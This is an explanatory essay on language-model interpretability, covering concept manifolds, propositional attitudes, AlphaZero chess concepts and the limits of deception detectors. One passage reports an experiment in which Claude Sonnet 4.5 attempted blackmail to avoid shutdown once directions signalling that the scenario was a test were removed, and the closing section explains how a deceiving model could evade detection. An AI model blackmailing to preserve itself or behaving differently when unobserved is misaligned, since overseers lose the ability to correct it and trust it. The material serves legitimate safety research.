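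The main difficulty is that many sentences could come next. Suppose two continuations are equally likely and have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model trained to minimise the squared error will predict their average, (0.5, 0.5), which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. The Meta team got better results with diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and gradually refines it into one plausible vector. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was competitive with ordinary language models of similar size at summarising text, including in languages other than English. The team acknowledged that the model was still far from matching the best language models of the time.

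SONAR-LLM, a 2025 successor by other researchers, kept the sentence vectors but trained the model on how well the decoder reproduced the actual tokens. This removed the need for diffusion but brought tokens back into training.

These systems show that a network can make useful predictions with one vector per sentence. But their designers chose that unit, so the systems don't show that networks would divide thought into sentences on their own. A sentence vector may also have parts. SONAR's decoder has to recover who did what to whom from the vector, so the vector must carry that information in some form.

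### What a list of concepts leaves out

If a lens lists "waterfall", "frozen" and "path", we still can't tell whether the model takes the waterfall to be frozen, doubts it or is describing someone else's mistake. In 2025 Chalmers argued that interpretability should aim to recover propositional attitudes, which are states that combine a whole proposition with an attitude towards it, such as believing that the waterfall has frozen or wanting the path to be open. He proposed the goal of "thought logging", in which a system would record an AI's attitudes as they change. Hofstadter's imaginary being, who reads a person's beliefs off their neurons, has much the same task.

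Chalmers considered several existing methods and found each incomplete. Sparse autoencoders find concepts but don't show how the concepts combine. A probe can test for a proposition, but only one the researcher has already thought of. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, but it may not match what happens inside the model.

Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71 per cent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, that figure fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. It behaved as if it had lost the belief that the situation was a test, although the lens had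 shown only a list of words rather than a statement of that belief.

But "fake" also appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, where it seems to have referred to the results rather than the whole situation. The same entry can therefore be part of different beliefs, and the list doesn't show which. Removing the word's direction might interfere with both beliefs. The circuit that picks "Mary" because her name has not been repeated shows that models can sometimes treat a name as the value of a variable, but this falls far short of a record of what a model believes about her.

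On Ramsey and colleagues' view, there may also be no separate states to find. Chalmers's proposal doesn't depend on finding one stored item for each belief, because philosophers have long allowed that we can attribute beliefs by interpreting a system as a whole. A thought log might therefore be accurate without revealing any unit the size of a proposition.

The causal evidence is strongest for units about the size of a word, since researchers have removed, transplanted and exchanged such units and got the effects they predicted. But they usually targeted words, so they had fewer chances to find larger units. The nearly discrete grammar that Boleda describes suggests that some useful units are smaller than words. To test idioms, researchers could next copy the vector at the end of "break a leg" into a prompt that asks what an expression means, and see whether the model writes about luck or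 about an injury. To test propositions, they would have to exchange who loves whom while leaving John, Mary and loving unchanged, and then check whether the model's other answers about the couple change to match.

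## What of concepts that have no single direction or no name?

Most of the concepts discussed so far could each have a single direction. "Tuesday" may have one too, but anyone who has the concept also knows that Tuesday comes after Monday and before Wednesday, and a direction doesn't carry that information by itself. Other concepts may have a direction that nobody would think to look for because people have no word for them.

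### Seven points on a circle

Suppose a network represented the seven days of the week by seven directions at right angles to one another. Every pair of days would have a similarity of zero, so Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The network could still learn that Wednesday is two days after Monday, but it would have to learn which day comes two days later separately for each starting day. The order of the week would be stored only in the connections that produce the answers.

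A single direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, keeps the days in order but puts Sunday farther from Monday than any other day. A circle keeps the order and puts Sunday next to Monday. If the days are evenly spaced around it, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on to Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Moving forward two days means replacing x with −0.22x − 0.97y and y with 0.97x − 0.22y. This turns Monday into Wednesday and, apart from rounding, Saturday into Monday, and the same four weights work for every day of the week.

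We could still detect each day with a probe. A probe along Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative values for the other days. A researcher who trained seven probes would find seven word-sized concepts and could easily miss that they belong to one circle.

Language models do arrange the days of the week in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need several dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude can be split if they vary independently. Breeds of dog can be split if each has its own direction and only one is active at a time, and so could the days if they had seven separate directions. A circle of days can't be split in either of these ways, whichever axes are chosen.

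The researchers grouped sparse-autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

To find out whether models compute with these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what it would get by guessing, so a model can have the circle and be unable to use it for this task.

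The team then trained a probe to turn the activity at the word "Monday" into a point on a circle. They moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activity at that word with its average over all the questions, so the only information left there about the day was an angle calculated from a formula. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer's activity from a question about the other day. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

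Because the probe could use five numbers, it could have arranged the seven days in a circle even if the model doesn't. But the plane the researchers found by grouping latents worked nearly as well in layer 8 of Mistral. It also worked in layer 6, where a probe trained on layer 8 had failed. This makes it much less likely that the probe created the circle. The experiment doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating the circle, since later layers could use the angle to look up the answer. Engels and colleagues found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and they don't know whether the models have few such features or the method missed them.

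### How full is this line?

Models also keep track of quantities that people rarely put into words. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Suppose each line can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum". The model receives only text tokens, which don't include their character counts.

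After the second layer, a linear probe predicted the number of characters so far almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, even though the model did not store the count along a single direction. The model's average activity for each count from 1 to 150 formed a curve that twisted through about six dimensions. On a straight line, the model would have to place 150 very far out or crowd neighbouring counts so closely that it could hardly distinguish them. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

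Ten latents covered the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so their relative activity indicated the count. This is much like Hinton and colleagues' coarse coding, in which overlapping zones give an accurate position. None of the latents stands for a particular number, and no single word means "somewhere around 45 characters since the last line break".

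The curved layout also lets the model compare the count with the width of the line. The width lies on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore respond when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head alone would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

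Removing the dimensions that contain the curve mainly harmed the model's predictions of line breaks, and replacing the activity with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also produced something like a visual illusion by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, which disrupted the prediction of a line break even though the line's length stayed the same. Some of the heads that count characters also respond to "@@", which marks positions in a format programmers use for listing changes to a file. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

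### Many latents for one curve

A concept manifold is a curve or surface on which a network lays out the values of one concept. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a manifold in different ways, and Bhalla and colleagues say it "captures" the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. The group should have no more latents than the space the manifold occupies has dimensions. For a circle in a plane, the limit is two latents, although a circle around zero would need three because latents can't have negative activity.

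The alternative is tiling, in which each latent covers only part of the manifold. The manifold is shattered if different latents are active on different parts of the curve, such as one for each day. It is diluted if many overlapping latents are active at once and no small group of them can capture the manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when they could use about four latents at a time. With fewer, they scattered each manifold among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, they diluted it.

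They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined manifolds for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructions kept improving as the researchers added latents well beyond the number of dimensions a manifold occupied. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For the days of the week, each latent tended to specialise in one day.

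If the days lie on a circle, the autoencoder's latents for days are pieces of one structure that happen to have names, which makes them weaker evidence for word-sized units than they seem. The points between the named days may matter too. When the researchers moved the model's activity gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", its output probabilities also changed gradually.

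To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a small comparison using nine latents from three known manifolds, the method worked better than grouping latents with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things can muddle the groups.

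### Is everything a network knows a feature?

Manifolds are a fairly mild problem for the linear representation hypothesis, because they still occupy only a few dimensions and we can widen the definition of a feature to include them. A stronger version of the hypothesis, that a network computes only with directions and each direction has its own meaning, is harder to defend. If it were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely, and we could check whether the network was safe by going through the list. The many directions already found are good evidence that networks represent some things this way, but weak evidence that they represent everything this way, because the usual tools look for directions.

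The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program could have an explicit rule for how knights move, or it could have only many processes that together produce legal knight moves. A program may also choose one move over another because it searched thousands of continuations and that move led to better results, without necessarily representing the reason the move is better. An animal can behave in ways that tend to leave it with many descendants, though nothing in its brain represents that goal.

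A network cannot have an explicit feature for everything it uses. Suppose it recognises Arabic by activating a feature for Arabic. Something still has to determine when that feature becomes active, and if this always took another feature, the explanation would never end. Some features may also make sense only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the count may not correspond to anything in its input or output.

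One reply is that a network that acts on a distinction has to separate the cases somewhere. If it separates them with a flat boundary, a case's position along the direction perpendicular to that boundary shows which side it is on. A model that decides to deceive someone may therefore have a direction for that decision even if it has none for its goal, though the direction would not show why the model made the decision.

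Defenders of the strong version can also say that the missing features exist but are too strange for people to interpret. This is difficult to test, because researchers would fail to find a readable feature whether it was absent or just too strange. The strong version also becomes difficult to test if its defenders widen the definition of a feature whenever a counterexample turns up.

The study of line breaks gives the defenders better support. Gurnee and colleagues found that the activity of the ten latents described the character count completely, apart from a small reconstruction error. This description in terms of separate features was true but needlessly complicated, and they call the extra effort a "complexity tax". The result answers the objection for one quantity that a model computes in a few layers, but a goal that emerges from a long search could still have no feature of its own.

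### Chess ideas without names

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any person, so it may have useful concepts that human players lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such concepts and teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that it had considered. They assumed that a concept explained the choice and searched for a direction v such that

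v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation vector for the chosen continuation and z⁻ the vector for a weaker one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they selected the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which favours directions that involve few units.

Most of the candidate directions were useless or already familiar. To count as a concept, a direction had to be teachable, so the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and tested whether that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also required that the direction could be rebuilt better from patterns of activity typical of AlphaZero's games than from patterns typical of human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent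 of the remainder, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
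| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles in each round, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying and 24 out of 52 afterwards. All four players improved, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. The players may have learned AlphaZero's general style, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues had made this comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones.

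One of the concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The pawn move weakens Black's position enough to allow a queen sacrifice later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

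The concept has no accepted name, and the researchers explain it partly through its connections to familiar ideas such as space and recapturing. It may be a new way of weighing old concepts rather than a new concept. Grandmasters learn principles such as keeping the king safe, and Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero follows these less strictly. A plan like this is closer in size to a phrase or a sentence than to a word. But the players apparently learned some of it from examples alone, so people can start to use a concept before they have a word for it, even if a word would help them discuss it.

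### Coining words for machines

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. In their view, familiar labels can mislead. If a network has a unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative, calling it a "sentiment" unit suggests that the network understands sentiment as people do. A new label would remind researchers that they still have to find out what it means.

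Words that survive tend to be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. In their proposal, Hewitt and colleagues say they think descriptions of a network should also fall between these extremes, because a complete map of its connections would be too detailed to understand. Neuroscientists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a small worm, and that wasn't enough to explain how the worm works.

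Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not sufficient, even if people can use them to describe anything at enough length, because a long description is awkward to reuse. English speakers can combine "house" with other words to make "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be hard if they had to describe a house every time. In response to the objection that the concepts of people and machines will converge as models improve, Hewitt and colleagues say they expect them to diverge once machines surpass people, as AlphaZero did in chess.

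As a first test, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only their vectors, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word made the model follow limits on the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard for a good answer. The first two are human concepts that already have names, and the third is a machine's version of a familiar concept. The experiment shows that new words can control a model, but not that people can learn an unfamiliar concept this way.

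Coining new words for a model's concepts also can't show that those concepts were already the size of words. A new word for a region of a curve, or for a chess plan ten moves long, makes the concept word-sized for the people who use the word, but it doesn't change the model's representation.

### When a detector finds nothing

If someone looks for a direction for deception in a model and finds none, that is weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving its users, because the search could miss deception in several ways.

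A model might record the difference between honest and misleading answers in a form that difference-in-means can't find. Suppose activity along one direction measures the model's expressed confidence minus its real confidence. Honest answers lie at 0, answers that overstate its confidence at 1, and answers that understate it at −1. If the two kinds of misleading answer are equally common, their average is 0, the same as for honest answers. Difference-in-means then finds no direction for misleading answers, although the model has recorded which answers mislead.

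Combining latents doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU latents that must all be active can pick out a concept exactly only if no other cases lie between the concept's own cases. Here the honest answers lie between the two kinds of misleading answer, so no such group can pick out the misleading ones exactly. Two detectors would work if either one could flag an answer on its own, but a researcher would first have to realise that there were two kinds of misleading answer.

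Researchers can also look for the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues began their study of line breaks by training probes, but made little progress because they hadn't separated the number of characters in a line from its width. The model represented both quantities unusually clearly, but they found this out only after using latents learned without labels to work out what to look for. Deception is much less well defined than the length of a line, and a model's concept of it might include white lies, exclude misleading silence, or differ from the human concept in some way that has no name. A tendency to deceive might also be tacit, with no feature of its own.

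What researchers find also depends on their method. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders in tests on harmful intent. A team that had used only the autoencoders would have missed information that was present in the model's activity.

The more often a detector catches real cases, the more a negative result should reassure us. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceiving us, and the detector gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If it catches 95 per cent of real cases, a negative result lowers the chance of deception to about 0.6 per cent. If it catches 60 per cent, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by training models to deceive in known ways, but a detector that does well on those models may do much worse on a kind of deception nobody has thought of. If it catches only 10 per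 cent of such cases, a negative result lowers the chance of that kind of deception from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent.
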